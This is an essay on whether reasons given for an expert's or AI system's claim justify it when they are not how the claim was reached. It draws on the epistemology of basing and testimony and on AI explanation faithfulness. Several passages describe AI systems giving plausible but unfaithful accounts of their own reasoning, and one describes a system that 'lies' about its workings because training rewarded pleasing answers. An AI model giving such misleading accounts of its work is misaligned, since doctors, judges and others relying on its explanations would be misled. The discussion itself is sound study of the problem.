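# Can an explanation justify an expert's or an AI system's claim if it is not how the claim was reached?

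## What is the difference between reasons for a claim and an account of how it was reached?

Experts often support a claim with reasons that played no part in how they reached it, and AI systems that generate an explanation along with an answer can do the same. Epistemologists, who study knowledge and justified belief, have long studied the related problem of when one person may believe something because another person said it. Computer scientists faced their own version of this problem once they had built programs whose inner workings nobody could easily follow. Both groups ask whether such reasons can entitle a listener to believe the claim, or whether the listener needs to know how the speaker actually reached it.

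Suppose a radiologist who has read many thousands of chest scans looks at a new one and judges, in about a second, that a small nodule in the lung is malignant. She learned to do this from examples and can't list which features of the image led her to that judgment. When the patient's doctor asks her why, she looks at the nodule again, opens last year's scan, and answers that the border is irregular and the nodule has grown. Both statements are true, and both features are signs of malignancy. But she had already made her judgment before she opened last year's scan, so the growth can't have led her to it. Suppose also that the border didn't lead her to it, and that she would have said "malignant" even if the border had been smooth.

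An AI system could take her place. A neural network trained on scans with known diagnoses receives the new scan and outputs "malignant". A language model attached to the network has access to both scans and generates a short paragraph about the irregular border and the growth. The network never received last year's scan. The paragraph describes the nodule accurately, but it doesn't describe how the network reached its output.

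### Two things that "explain your claim" can ask for

*Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021), a paper on standards for AI systems that avoid asserting falsehoods, distinguishes two kinds of explanation that a system could give for a statement. A "rationalising explanation" shows why the statement is rational to believe, by giving an argument, evidence or a proof. A "process explanation" describes how the system came to believe the statement. This can be as short as naming the Wikipedia article the system took the statement from, or as long as a full description of the system's algorithms.

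"Rationalising" sounds unkind in ordinary English. A more neutral word is *rationale*, which means reasons offered to show that a claim is true or reasonable to believe, whether or not they produced the claim. The irregular border and the growth make up a rationale. A process explanation from the radiologist would be much less detailed, something like "it looked like the malignant ones I've seen".

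*Leveraging generative AI for human understanding* (Meske, Brenne and colleagues, 2026) recounts that by 1983 the computer scientist William Swartout, who worked on programs that followed explicit rules, was distinguishing between explaining what a program did and justifying why that was the appropriate thing to do. Meske and colleagues put the contrast as two questions, "How did the model arrive at this output?" and "Why does this make sense?", and they think one person may need answers to both. For example, a radiologist might use a map of the image regions that influenced the system when checking an abnormality it had detected, but want a different sort of explanation to understand the clinical reasoning and pass it on.

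People who ask "why?" don't always make clear whether they want reasons for a claim or an account of how it was reached. According to *Deep opacity and AI* (2025), someone who is told only that a bank has rejected their credit card application wants a justification in terms of reasons, and a purely causal story about the computer would miss the point. The two can overlap. *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents* (2026) quotes a survey of AI research, according to which a justification explains why a decision is a good one, and "may or may not do so by explaining how it was made".

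### Good reasons can be unfaithful, and faithful accounts can be bad reasons

An explanation is *faithful* if it accurately represents the process that produced the claim. The usage comes from AI research, where Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, helped to fix it. Whether a rationale is any good is a separate matter. That depends on whether the facts it cites are true and on how strongly they support the claim. All four combinations can occur with the nodule:

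| | Faithful | Unfaithful |
|---|---|---|
| **Good rationale** | A trainee measures the border, compares the two scans, concludes from them that the nodule is malignant, and cites both. | The radiologist judges at a glance and afterwards cites the border and the growth. |
| **Bad rationale** | A radiologist admits that she has called every nodule malignant since she missed a cancer last month. | The network responds to the nodule's texture, and the attached language model cites a smooth border, which points the other way if it points anywhere. |

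The radiologist's admission gives nobody a reason to think that this nodule is malignant, but the patient's doctor would still want to hear it, because it's a reason to discount the radiologist's verdict. A faithful explanation is valuable partly because it can lower confidence in a claim when the process behind it turns out to be poor.

AI researchers have drawn the same line in their own terms. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023), a study of systems that answer questions about images, quotes a warning against confusing faithfulness with the provision of a correct argument for the answer, since a correct argument has nothing to do with how the model decided. Jacovi and Goldberg describe how one could build a system that has the second property without the first. Engineers attach an extra text generator to a model and train it on explanations that people have written. The generator will then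 produce the sort of thing a person would find convincing, with no guarantee that any of it matches what the model did. (This is roughly how the nodule system works.)

An explanation can also be faithful without being useful. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) examines systems in which one component selects words from a text and a second classifies the text from those words alone. Researchers often call the selected words a "rationale", a narrower use of the term than the one above, and count them as faithful because the classifier provably received nothing else. But the selecting component could determine the answer by itself and encode it in the *position* of the words, for example by picking from the beginning of the text for one answer and from the end for the other. To test whether the positions carried such information, Jacovi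 and Goldberg trained another program to predict the system's decision from the positions alone. On film reviews with two possible verdicts, it was correct about 69% of the time for one of the systems, against 50% for chance. They point out that this doesn't prove that the classifier used the signal, only that nothing rules it out. Someone who took the selected words to be the grounds for the verdict could therefore be wrong, even though the selection met the usual standard for faithfulness.

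Jacovi and Goldberg mainly contrast faithfulness with *plausibility*, which is how convincing an explanation is to people. Plausibility also differs from being a good rationale. If the language model wrote falsely that the nodule had doubled in size, the paragraph would be as plausible as before to anyone without access to the scans. The doctor can compare the two scans to see whether the nodule has grown, but she can't look inside the network or the radiologist to see whether the growth led to the conclusion. Jacovi and Goldberg say that people cannot judge faithfulness by reading an explanation, because anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation.

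Faithfulness also comes in degrees. An explanation that a person can read leaves out some of what it explains, so Jacovi and Goldberg want researchers to ask whether it is faithful *enough* for a given use. Researchers have no direct way to check this. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes current practice as a collection of indirect tests that rest on different assumptions and can give different results.

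An explanation is *post hoc* if its author composed it after the claim was settled. The term describes only timing, though people often confuse it with "unfaithful". The trainee who measured the border on Monday and writes up her reasons on Tuesday gives a post hoc explanation that is faithful. Writing an explanation before the claim is settled doesn't guarantee that it is faithful. Many language models write out step-by-step text, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer, and researchers have to test whether that text is faithful.

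An unfaithful explanation can also be confused with a lie. Suppose the radiologist says "I called it malignant because of the border" and sincerely believes this, but is wrong about her own thinking. She isn't lying: in Evans and colleagues' terms, she is honest, because she says what she believes, but not truthful, because what she says is false. If she says only that the border is irregular and the nodule has grown, she hasn't said anything false, but a doctor who assumes she based her verdict on these features will be mistaken.

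The line is harder to draw for AI systems. Evans and colleagues define a lie as a false statement that is strategically selected for the speaker's benefit, with little or no effort to make it true. Their definition does not require an intention to deceive. Under it, a system whose training rewarded pleasing accounts of its own workings and gave no weight to accuracy might well lie about itself without having any belief about whether those accounts were true.

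### What a listener has to go on

When the radiologist tells the patient that the nodule is malignant, he will probably believe it because she said so. This is *testimony*, which means telling someone something so that they can believe it because they were told. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* surveys philosophers' disagreements about the finer conditions. C. A. J. Coady requires the speaker to have the relevant competence or credentials, but Elizabeth Fricker does not. For Jennifer Lackey, something can count as testimony for the hearer if the hearer reasonably takes it as conveying information, whatever the speaker intended. Her version looks like the easiest to extend to a neural network, although one could still deny that a network performs an act of communication at all.

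Besides the doctor's word, the patient may have her *track record*, which is how often her past claims of the same kind proved right, such as how many of the last hundred nodules she called malignant were confirmed by biopsy. In the philosophy of testimony, reductionists hold that a listener always needs some positive reason of this kind to think the speaker reliable. Non-reductionists hold that a listener may believe what people say by default, though they agree that the default can fail.

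A *defeater* is new information that removes or weakens the justification for a belief. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Defeaters* (2021) gives the example of someone who spoons from a bowl labelled "sugar" and then tastes salt in the coffee. For the nodule, a biopsy that finds only scar tissue would be a defeater because it counts against the claim itself. News that the radiologist had been awake for thirty hours would also be a defeater because it weakens the link between her verdict and the truth, though it isn't evidence about the nodule itself. The news can matter even if the patient doesn't accept it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Epistemological Problems of Testimony* counts both doubts that a hearer has and doubts that the hearer ought to have given the evidence. Much of the dispute over unfaithful explanations is about whether "those weren't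 her real reasons" is a defeater and, if so, what it defeats.

A person can also have good reasons for a belief without holding it for those reasons. Silva and Oliveira, in *Propositional Justification and Doxastic Justification*, say that a person has *propositional justification* for a claim when they have sufficient reasons to believe it, whether or not they believe it. They have *doxastic justification* when they also believe it and the belief is connected to those reasons in the right way (most philosophers say that it must be *based* on them). If the patient's brother has seen both scans and knows what the border and the growth mean, he has propositional justification for thinking the nodule malignant, but if he believes it because of a dream, he lacks doxastic justification. The radiologist's case is less clear. Once she has looked at the border and the growth, she has those reasons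 too, but her belief came from something else, which may be a very reliable skill.

How much a piece of evidence should move a listener has a standard measure, the *likelihood ratio*: how probable the evidence is if the claim is true, divided by how probable it is if the claim is false. Say that the doctor starts at even odds, 1 to 1, that the nodule is malignant. Say also, with made-up numbers, that 60% of malignant nodules have an irregular border and 20% of benign ones do. Then

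new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio = 1 × (0.60 / 0.20) = 3,

so the odds are now 3 to 1, which is a probability of 75%.

This calculation doesn't include how the radiologist reached her conclusion. The doctor would revise her estimate by the same amount if a passing student had pointed out the border. But the ratio of 3 is for the border itself, and the doctor can use it because she can see the border. The patient, who can't read a scan, has only someone's statement that the border is irregular, and the ratio for that statement may be different. The philosopher Alvin Goldman calls the doctor's kind of justification "direct argumentative justification", which comes from assessing the premises and the support they give. He calls the patient's kind "indirect argumentative justification", which comes from signs of expertise in the way a speaker argues.

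### Two positions

One position is that an explanation must track the reasoning that produced the claim. Evans and colleagues give some support for this when they observe that knowing the source of a belief helps in evaluating it. Jacovi and Goldberg warn of a case in which a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that she takes to be the model's actual reasoning. If the explanation is plausible but unfaithful to that reasoning, they write, this may be "the worst-case scenario". On this position, the radiologist's answer about the border and the growth, even if it is true, doesn't support her verdict in the way it appears to.

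The other position is that a well-evidenced rationale is enough. Górski (2026) comes close to it in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law*. He argues that a list of numerical weights is of little use to a consumer whom a bank has refused credit, and that "justifiability", meaning reasoning grounded in legal and social norms, is a better standard than an account of the system's internal logic. But he still reads the legal right to explanation as including the technical account. Meske and colleagues also want explanations that make sense to practitioners, but as a supplement to technical ones and still bound by fidelity. The pure position goes further and holds that if the border is irregular, the nodule has grown, and these facts make cancer likely, then the doctor has what she needs to believe the claim. It treats how the radiologist or the network reached the claim as a separate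 question about them.

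## Does an expert's claim carry knowledge if the stated reasons are not why the expert believes it?

A patient who can't read scans has to take the radiologist's word that the nodule is malignant, so it matters to him whether she knows it. Philosophers commonly hold that knowing something requires believing it for good reasons, and here the reasons she gives are not the ones that led to her belief. Whether she knows therefore depends on *basing*, the relation between a belief and the reasons for which someone holds it. A further question is whether the patient could learn something from her that she doesn't know herself.

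### The lawyer and the tarot cards

The philosopher Keith Lehrer published the best-known test case in 1971. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Basing Relation* retells it, all the evidence indicates that a lawyer's client committed the first seven of eight murders, and everyone believes he committed the eighth as well. The lawyer has absolute faith in tarot cards, and he believes the client is innocent of the eighth murder because the cards indicate it. He then goes back through the evidence and finds a complicated line of reasoning which shows that the client is indeed innocent of it. He sees that the reasoning works, but he wants one culprit for all eight murders so badly that the reasoning alone could never have convinced him, and he keeps believing only because of the cards.

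On the causal view, the most common view of basing, a belief is based on a reason only if the reason produces the belief or keeps it in place. The lawyer's belief is then based on the cards, and he doesn't know that his client is innocent. Alvin Goldman took this side in 1979. When he clearly imagined the lawyer forming his belief solely because of the cards, he found it wrong to say that the lawyer knew, or even that his belief was justified. *Recent Work On The Basing Relation* (Korcz 1997) gives three supporting points from Robert Audi. If the cards had come out the other way, the lawyer would have believed, falsely, that his client was guilty. He would have believed his client was innocent even if the client had done it. He would also have believed other falsehoods if the cards had pointed to them, for example that the client's spouse was the murderer. So his belief was true only by luck.

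Lehrer thought that the lawyer does know. According to *On the Causal-Doxastic Theory of the Basing Relation* (Mittag, 2002), he argued that the lawyer needs a correct answer to the question "How do you know?" and that his line of reasoning gives him one. But the question is ambiguous in the same way as "explain your claim". The lawyer has an excellent answer if it asks for a rationale, but if it asks for a process explanation, the true answer is that he got his belief from the cards.

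Korcz replies that Audi's objections all stem from the unreliability of the cards. If the cards were completely reliable and the lawyer knew it, he would be justified, and the reasoning could add to his justification. This answers Audi but weakens the example, because the lawyer could then know that his client is innocent without the reasoning.

Bondy and Carter, in *The Superstitious Lawyer's Inference*, defend part of Lehrer's verdict. They argue that drawing an inference from evidence is enough to base a belief on it, and that Lehrer's lawyer draws such an inference because he regards his belief in the evidence as a good reason for his belief in the client's innocence. They support this with a simpler case, in which a lawyer reasons carefully and skilfully from good evidence to her client's innocence, but a cabal of brain scientists has made such evidence unable to affect what she believes.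 They challenge the causal theorist to explain why this interference should matter when she has reasoned normally. They conclude that both lawyers base their beliefs on the evidence and that these beliefs are plausibly justified.

But they don't claim that Lehrer's lawyer *knows* his client is innocent. The lawyer could easily have drawn a different card, so he could easily have been wrong. For someone who has to rely on the lawyer's word, this concession matters more than the credit he gets for reasoning well. A friend who hears only "he's innocent" wants to know how likely the lawyer would be to say this if it were false.

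### Reasons that arrive late

The causal view doesn't require a reason to be present when the belief is formed. The Stanford Encyclopedia compares a reason that sustains a belief to a rope that holds up a hanging plant, and a rope can start holding up a plant that something else lifted into place. So the growth of the nodule, which can't have led the radiologist to her verdict, may be part of why she still holds it a minute later. Mittag suspects that a similar effect influences reactions to one of Korcz's versions of the lawyer case. Readers may be assuming that the good reasoning has begun to support the lawyer's belief, as it normally would.

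It would be hard to tell whether this had happened to the radiologist. Suppose she learns that last year's scan belonged to somebody else, and she sticks to her verdict. The growth may still have been supporting her verdict until then, because a belief can have two supports, each enough on its own. She could lose one and go on believing because of the other.

Marshall Swain proposed a looser test, partly to deal with Lehrer's lawyer. Roughly, a belief is also based on a reason that would have caused it if the actual causes had been missing. By this test, the lawyer's belief is based on the line of reasoning. The radiologist's belief is based on the border and the growth if they would have convinced her without the glance.

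Joseph Tolliver objected to Swain's test with the example of a student who measures the length of a pendulum and calculates from it how long each swing takes. If she had held both beliefs without taking the measurement, her belief about the swing would have supported her belief about the length. Swain's test therefore seems to count her belief about the swing as a basis for her belief about the length, when the reverse is true. Similarly, a radiologist who has already decided that a nodule is malignant may see its border as irregular because she expects it to be, and then cite the border as support for her diagnosis.

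Some accounts of what a belief is based on leave out causes altogether. *Epistemic basing relation* (Bondy, 2017) lists one on which the basis of a belief depends on what the person would say if asked to defend it. If this account applied to experts, a sincere answer to "why do you think so?" could hardly ever be wrong about the basis of the belief. Nobody could then discover that the border wasn't the radiologist's real reason, although this seems like something a researcher could discover.

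### A belief can have a good basis that its holder can't state

Suppose that the radiologist's belief is not based on the border or the growth, either at first or later. It is still based on how the nodule looked to her. Many accounts of basing allow this, since they count perceptual states as reasons and don't require people to be aware of all their reasons. Korcz imagines a bar that sends its customers subliminal messages saying that it sells hot pretzels. Many of them come to believe it without knowing why. If a customer responds reliably to such messages, Korcz thinks, we might plausibly say that she *knows* the bar sells pretzels. If asked how she knows, she might mistakenly say that she smelled them, but she would still be right that the bar sells them.

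The radiologist is in a similar position, except that she acquired her sensitivity through long training. John Turri's version of the causal view helps explain why the training matters. He holds that you believe something for a particular reason if the way that reason causes the belief manifests your cognitive traits, meaning your settled habits or dispositions for forming beliefs. A trained eye seems to be such a trait.

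If the patient finds out that the radiologist's explanation was unfaithful, he learns that her belief doesn't have the basis he thought it had, but not that its actual basis is bad. The lawyer relied on a pack of cards, whereas the radiologist relies on her experience with thousands of scans. Psychologists would have to measure how accurate such glances are, and the answer may differ from one kind of expert to another.

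A faithful explanation doesn't guarantee that a belief is justified either. Turri, in *On the Relationship between Propositional and Doxastic Justification*, argues that someone can base a belief on good reasons and still not be justified, because they use the reasons badly. Suppose two jurors know that the defendant had a motive and had threatened the victim, that several witnesses saw him at the scene, and that his fingerprints were all over the weapon. Both conclude from these facts that he is guilty. One sees that the facts make his guilt overwhelmingly likely, while the other believes that they do on the basis of a tea-leaf reading. Turri says that only the first juror is justified in believing that the defendant is guilty.

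Turri's other example avoids the objection that the second juror has added a bad reason to the good ones, because both men in it have only good reasons. Each knows that the Spurs will win if they play the Pistons and that the Spurs will play the Pistons, and each concludes that the Spurs will win. Mr. Ponens reaches this conclusion by ordinary logic. Mr. F. A. Lacy follows a rule that lets him infer anything from any two premises. Lacy's belief isn't justified, though he drew the same conclusion as Ponens from the same premises.

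Turri points out that his argument doesn't depend on Lehrer's lawyer or on any particular account of basing. The argument does limit what a listener can get from an explanation that lists the speaker's real reasons. Ponens and Lacy could each list their reasons honestly and accurately, and the lists would be identical. A listener would have to see how the two men handle other questions to tell them apart. For example, Lacy's rule would also let him conclude from the same premises that the Pistons will win.

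### What a listener gets from a speaker

Suppose the radiologist knows that the nodule is malignant. Burge (1993), in *Content Preservation*, gives an influential account of how that knowledge could reach the patient. Burge begins with Descartes, who noticed that nobody keeps every step of a long deduction in mind at once. By the end, you only remember having gone through the earlier steps. For Burge, memory here preserves what you worked out earlier and doesn't give you a further reason to believe it. He thinks talking to people works similarly. *Is verbal communication a purely preservative process?* (1998) attributes to him the view that the psychological processes underlying verbal communication preserve beliefs, and that the justification of those beliefs doesn't depend on how reliable the processes are.

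If testimony transmits the speaker's own justification, what the radiologist passes on to the patient is whatever justification her trained glance gave her. The border and the growth don't need to come with it. He can know that the nodule is malignant because she told him, even though the explanation she attached to it was unfaithful. The lawyer's friends are worse off. If Goldman is right, the lawyer has no knowledge to transmit, and a friend who simply takes his word for it doesn't acquire any. (Someone who works through his argument in court is in another position, because they aren't relying on his word alone.)

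Jennifer Lackey's best-known counterexample to the transmission view is Stella, a creationist schoolteacher who teaches evolution accurately from books by evolutionary biologists. Her pupils believe what she tells them and, Lackey argues, come to know it. Stella can't know it herself, because she doesn't believe it. Lackey concludes that a listener needs reliable statements from a speaker, whatever the speaker privately believes.

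Defenders of transmission can reply that only the *first* speaker in a chain must know the claim in some way other than by testimony. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that several of them hold this view, including Michael Dummett, Elizabeth Fricker and Burge in later work. On this view, Stella can pass on the biologists' knowledge that evolution happened without believing it herself. Carter and Nickel, in *On Testimony and Transmission*, note that critics have dismissed Lackey's case on this sort of ground. But they join Lackey and Peter Graham in rejecting the amended view, because they think a listener can sometimes gain knowledge by testimony even when the first speaker lacked it.

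The nodule example can be adapted into a case of this kind. Suppose that the radiologist loses all confidence after a lawsuit and no longer believes any of her own verdicts. She still writes "malignant" whenever a nodule looks malignant to her, as her job requires, and she is right as often as before. She isn't relaying somebody else's finding, so the chain starts with her, and she doesn't believe what she writes. A defender of transmission could say that the doctor who reads her report treats her as a kind of instrument rather than learning about the nodule from testimony. But the doctor may know nothing about her doubts. They change neither what she writes nor how often it is true, so it would be strange if they changed what he is entitled to believe. Lackey's position seems stronger here.

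Her view also applies to the lawyer, who in Korcz's telling searches the evidence for an argument he can present in court. If he would have kept quiet had he found no sound argument, his public statements could be reliable even though his beliefs follow the cards. But if he would have found something clever to say whatever the evidence was, his statements are no more reliable than the cards. Similarly, if the radiologist would have withdrawn her verdict on seeing from last year's scan that the nodule had shrunk, then looking at that scan made her statement more reliable, even though it played no part in her original judgment. A post hoc rationale can be worth something to a listener who can't check it, provided that the search for it could have stopped the speaker from making the claim.

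On Lackey's view, it also makes sense to judge a speaker's statements one at a time. "It's malignant", "it has grown" and "I called it malignant because of the border" are three claims, and the radiologist could be very reliable about nodules and scans but unreliable about her own mind. If the patient discovers that the third claim is false, he needn't doubt the first. He would have reason to doubt it if he had trusted her verdict only because he thought she had worked it out from the border, or if the mistake suggested that she is generally careless about what she says.

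### Can an AI system testify?

The accounts of basing above describe relations between a person's mental states. If the neural network that outputs "malignant" has no beliefs, it has none that could be well or badly based, so it makes little sense to ask whether it is justified in the way a radiologist might be. We can still ask what in the scan led to the output, and whether the attached language model's paragraph describes this faithfully.

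On the original transmission view, a system that knows nothing has no knowledge to pass on. On the amended view, some of the language model's statements can still carry knowledge. If its paragraph includes the statement that irregular borders are a sign of malignancy, that may trace back to doctors who knew it and wrote it down. "This nodule is malignant" can't trace back to anyone in that way, because the people who diagnosed the training scans knew only about the nodules in those scans.

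A defender of transmission must therefore say that the patient learns about his nodule by some route other than testimony. *Testimony* (2000), a doctoral dissertation, rejects the reductionist idea that experience must first show us that what people say is reliable, because it finds this too demanding. That may be right about everyday conversation, where few people have checked their sources, but it is less obviously right about a medical system, which somebody can test on a few thousand scans before a hospital uses it.

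Lackey's view more easily allows for AI testimony, because Stella's pupils could learn from her without her believing what she said. But Stella understood her words, decided to say them, and could have taken them back. It isn't clear that a network does any of this, so one can accept that reliable statements are enough for testimony and still deny that the network has *stated* anything. Lackey's own definition of testimony depends on how the hearer reasonably takes the output, so the output could still count as testimony for the patient.

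Other philosophers hold what is often called the assurance view, that telling someone something means giving them your word. The speaker takes responsibility for the truth of what she says, and this is part of what entitles the listener to believe her. Nobody can sue a chatbot or strike it off a medical register, so the patient could rely on its claim as on a person's word only if someone accountable took responsibility for the claim, such as the doctor who signs the report or the company that sells the system.

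But accountability may add little to the patient's reasons for believing the claim if he already knows how accurate its source is. Suppose, with invented figures, that fair tests found the network right about 95 nodules in 100, and that its maker refuses all liability. A radiologist who signs her reports and answers for her mistakes is right about 80 in 100. If the patient only wants to know whether his nodule is malignant, the network's output is better evidence. The threat of a lawsuit may make the radiologist more careful, but the figure of 80 already includes the effect of that care. Accountability also gives the patient someone to turn to if the verdict is wrong, and gives the maker a motive to keep the system accurate after future updates.

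A defender of the assurance view could reply that a patient who relies on the test figures is treating the network's output as evidence, as he would a blood test, rather than taking anyone's word. That seems correct, but people can still learn from a blood test that they are ill.

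## If a listener can check the reasons, does it matter how they were found?

Suppose someone says that 8051 is not a prime number and gives 83 × 97 as the reason. You can do the multiplication in under a minute and get 8051, so the claim is true. The speaker's method and motives don't affect whether 8051 is prime. They may have noticed that 8051 is 90² − 7², which equals (90 − 7) × (90 + 7), or they may have run a computer program or guessed. They may even have meant to deceive you and given correct factors by mistake.

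The patient in the last section had to take something from the radiologist, whether it was her knowledge or just a reliable statement. You take nothing on trust from the person who offers the factors. Your belief rests on a multiplication that you did yourself, so you can know that 8051 isn't prime even if the speaker doesn't. (This is what Goldman calls direct argumentative justification.)

How someone found the factors would still matter if you wanted to know something about that person. Someone who spotted the two squares could probably also factor 9991, which is 100² − 3², but someone who relied on the cards probably couldn't.

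### Answers that are hard to find and easy to check

Computer scientists call the pair of factors a *certificate*, a short piece of information that lets someone confirm an answer without repeating the search for it. Certificates are most useful when the search is long. Finding the two enormous primes whose product is a given six-hundred-digit number can take longer than anyone could wait, but a computer can multiply the primes to check them in a fraction of a second. A delivery firm may spend days looking for a route that takes a van through sixty towns in under 2,000 kilometres, but anybody with a map can then check the route by adding up the distances.

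A proof can justify a theorem without showing how the mathematician found it. She may have had the idea after a dozen failed attempts that the published proof leaves out, but a reader who follows every step has what he needs to believe the theorem. If the proof is written in a formal language, a computer program can check the steps, although the reader must still check that the formal statement means what the mathematician says it means.

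Some claims don't come with an easily checked certificate. No single multiplication shows that 8053 is prime. The obvious way to check is to divide it by each of the 24 primes up to 89, which is enough because a number that isn't prime always has a prime factor no larger than its square root. Mathematicians have found shorter proofs for large primes, but following them takes more than school arithmetic. If the delivery firm claims that *no* route through the sixty towns is shorter than 2,000 kilometres, nobody knows a general way to make that claim quick to check.

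### Discovery and justification

The usual terms for an idea's origin and its support are "context of discovery" and "context of justification". According to Aufrecht (2010), in *Values in Science*, the philosopher Hans Reichenbach coined them in 1938 to distinguish how scientists actually develop a theory from a rational reconstruction of it. Karl Popper made a sharper distinction. In a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Discovery* quotes, he says that how a new idea occurs to someone may interest psychologists but is "irrelevant to the logical analysis of scientific knowledge". For Popper, that analysis is about whether anyone can justify the idea and how it stands up to systematic tests.

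Rejecting a claim merely because of where it came from is what philosophers call the *genetic fallacy*. (*On Reichenbach's Distinction Between "Context of Discovery" and "Context of Justification"* describes his distinction as a modern form of the traditional one between genesis and validity.) If a prosecutor told the jury that Lehrer's lawyer got his belief from tarot cards, that wouldn't expose a flaw in the lawyer's argument, and jurors who can follow the argument should judge it on its merits. But asking about origins isn't a fallacy when you are relying on somebody's word, because the origin of the claim is then evidence of how far to trust it.

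The founders of modern science would have found Popper's position odd. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that Bacon, Descartes and Newton thought the strongest justification for a claim was that it had been reached by the correct method. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says this view changed in the nineteenth century, when more scientists came to establish hypotheses by testing their consequences. It then no longer seemed to matter how anyone had thought of the hypothesis.

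*Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* (Duede, 2022) applies the distinction to neural networks. One of its cases comes from the mathematics of knots, which have both geometric properties and algebraic ones, such as a quantity called the signature. Researchers suspected that the two kinds were connected but had only a vague idea how. They trained a network to predict a knot's signature from its geometry, and it was right about 78% of the time, against 25% for chance, which suggested that there was a connection. They then measured how much each geometric property contributed to the network's accuracy and built a conjecture from the three that contributed most. Nobody could say what rule the network was following, but Duede argues that nobody needed to, because the network's accuracy plays no part in proving the relationship.

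He doesn't extend this to everything a network outputs. When people treat the output as a finding in its own right, as they may in medical diagnosis, he thinks the opacity matters, because the reasons for the finding are inside the network and nobody can evaluate them. By this standard, the nodule network's "malignant" is worrying if the doctor acts on it directly, but much less so if she treats it as a reason to order a biopsy.

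*From Hallucination to Reliability* (2025) disputes the distinction, replying to Duede that discovery and justification are often intertwined. It adds that the distinction fails for a reliabilist, who holds that a belief's justification depends on how reliably the process behind it leads to the truth. Likelihood ratios lend this objection some support. Suppose two hypotheses pass the same test, and passing has a likelihood ratio of 3. The first came from a source that is right half the time, so its odds rise from 1:1 to 3:1, or 75%. The second came from a source that is right once in a hundred times, so its odds rise from 1:99 to 3:99, or about 3%. The listener has checked both results herself, but how likely each hypothesis is to be true still depends heavily on its source. The source would make no difference if the test were conclusive, as it is for the multiplication.

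### True reasons for a conclusion already reached

Now suppose somebody wants to persuade you that 8051 *is* prime. He tells you that it isn't divisible by 23 of the 24 primes up to 89, and you check each one and find that he is right. Each result makes it a little more likely that 8051 is prime, but he has left out 83, which does divide it.

Reasons can be true, relevant and easy to check, and still mislead, because the speaker chose them to support the claim. *Strategic Argumentation* lists people who can do this without lying, including a financial adviser on commission, a doctor who earns more from one treatment than from another, and an academic who presents results selectively. Milgrom (2008), in *What the Seller Won't Tell You*, describes a furnace salesman with a chart of one model's lifetime costs. The customer can check the sums on the chart but can't check what the salesman left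 off it.

*The Bottom Line*, an essay by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007), turns this into a parable. One of two sealed boxes, A and B, contains a diamond. Various imperfect signs indicate which. For example, boxes with diamonds are more likely to have a blue stamp. The owners bid to hire a "clever arguer", and the owner of box B wins. The arguer writes at the bottom of a sheet of paper that box B contains the diamond, then fills the space above with signs that favour B and leaves out any that favour A. Yudkowsky says that nothing the arguer adds above the bottom line can change how likely it is to be true, and that it is evidence only of which owner paid more. A "curious inquirer" instead lists all the signs first, works out the probability, and writes at the bottom that she puts it at 85% for box B. Different signs would have led her to a different number, so her number is evidence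 about which box contains the diamond.

*Against the Bottom Line*, an online discussion of the essay, points out that anyone who writes a bottom line must have selected it somehow, and that what matters is how good the method was. The arguer's mistake was to choose the last line by auction, not to write it first. The radiologist also reached her conclusion before she had her reasons, but she used a trained eye.

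Yudkowsky's companion essay, *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* (2007), looks at the same situation from the listener's side. You can't inspect the boxes, and the arguer may say only true things but needn't say everything he knows. Yudkowsky thinks that the arguer can't make you believe whatever he likes this way, even though each thing he says is valid evidence and so seems to require you to keep raising your estimate. He uses a coin to show where that reasoning goes wrong. The coin lands heads either two times in three or one time in three, and both are equally likely at the start. The arguer tosses it ten times and tells you that the fourth, sixth and ninth tosses were heads. The problem is to work out how likely it is that the coin favours heads.

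He answers that it could be almost anything, depending on how he chose which tosses to report. If he had decided beforehand to report those three tosses whatever they showed, each head doubles the odds, so they rise to 8 to 1, or 89%. If he reports every head and never mentions a tail, you would hear the same sentence, but the other seven tosses must have been tails, so the odds fall to 1 to 16, or 6%.

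The Monty Hall puzzle works the same way. You pick one of three doors, one of which hides a prize, and the host opens a different door and shows you an empty room. If he always opens an empty door that you didn't pick, you should switch to the remaining one. If he always opens door 2 whatever is behind it, the two remaining doors are equally good. If he opens a door only when you have picked the prize, you should keep your door. You can see that the room is empty, but you can't tell whether switching helps until you know the host's rule.

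### Three favourable findings out of ten

Some invented numbers show how much difference selection can make. Ten findings bear on a claim, and each is favourable with probability 0.6 if the claim is true and 0.4 if it is false. A listener starts at even odds. She picks three of the ten at random, and all three are favourable. Then

likelihood ratio = (0.6 / 0.4)³ = 1.5³ = 3.375,

which takes her to 77%.

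Now suppose that an advocate looks through all ten findings first, and always shows her three favourable ones if he can. He shows her three. She can verify them, and they are as true as the three in the random sample. But he would have shown her three favourable findings whenever at least three of the ten were favourable. The probability of that is 0.988 if the claim is true and 0.833 if it is false, so

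likelihood ratio = 0.988 / 0.833 ≈ 1.19,

which takes her only to 54%. He would nearly always have had three to show her, so she learns little when he does. She'd have learned far more if he had failed, since that would have taken her down to about 7%.

The calculation needs several assumptions. The findings must be independent of one another once we fix whether the claim is true, and they must carry equal weight. The advocate has seen all ten and can't forge any. When more than three are favourable, he picks among them at random, so that his choice doesn't give anything else away. The listener also has to know that there were ten findings and what rule he followed. Changing either of these changes the answer a great deal:

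| What the listener sees | Likelihood ratio | Probability from even odds |
|---|---|---|
| Three random findings, all favourable | 3.375 | 77% |
| Three favourable ones picked from four | 2.65 | 73% |
| Three favourable ones picked from ten | 1.19 | 54% |
| Three favourable ones picked from twenty | 1.00 | 50% |
| Eight favourable ones picked from ten, by an advocate who always shows eight if he can | 13.6 | 93% |
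| Three favourable ones from ten, by an advocate who shows every favourable one he has | 0.20 | 16% |

Selected evidence can therefore be strong. An advocate would very rarely be able to produce eight favourable findings out of ten for a false claim. If three were the most he could produce, the evidence would count against his claim.

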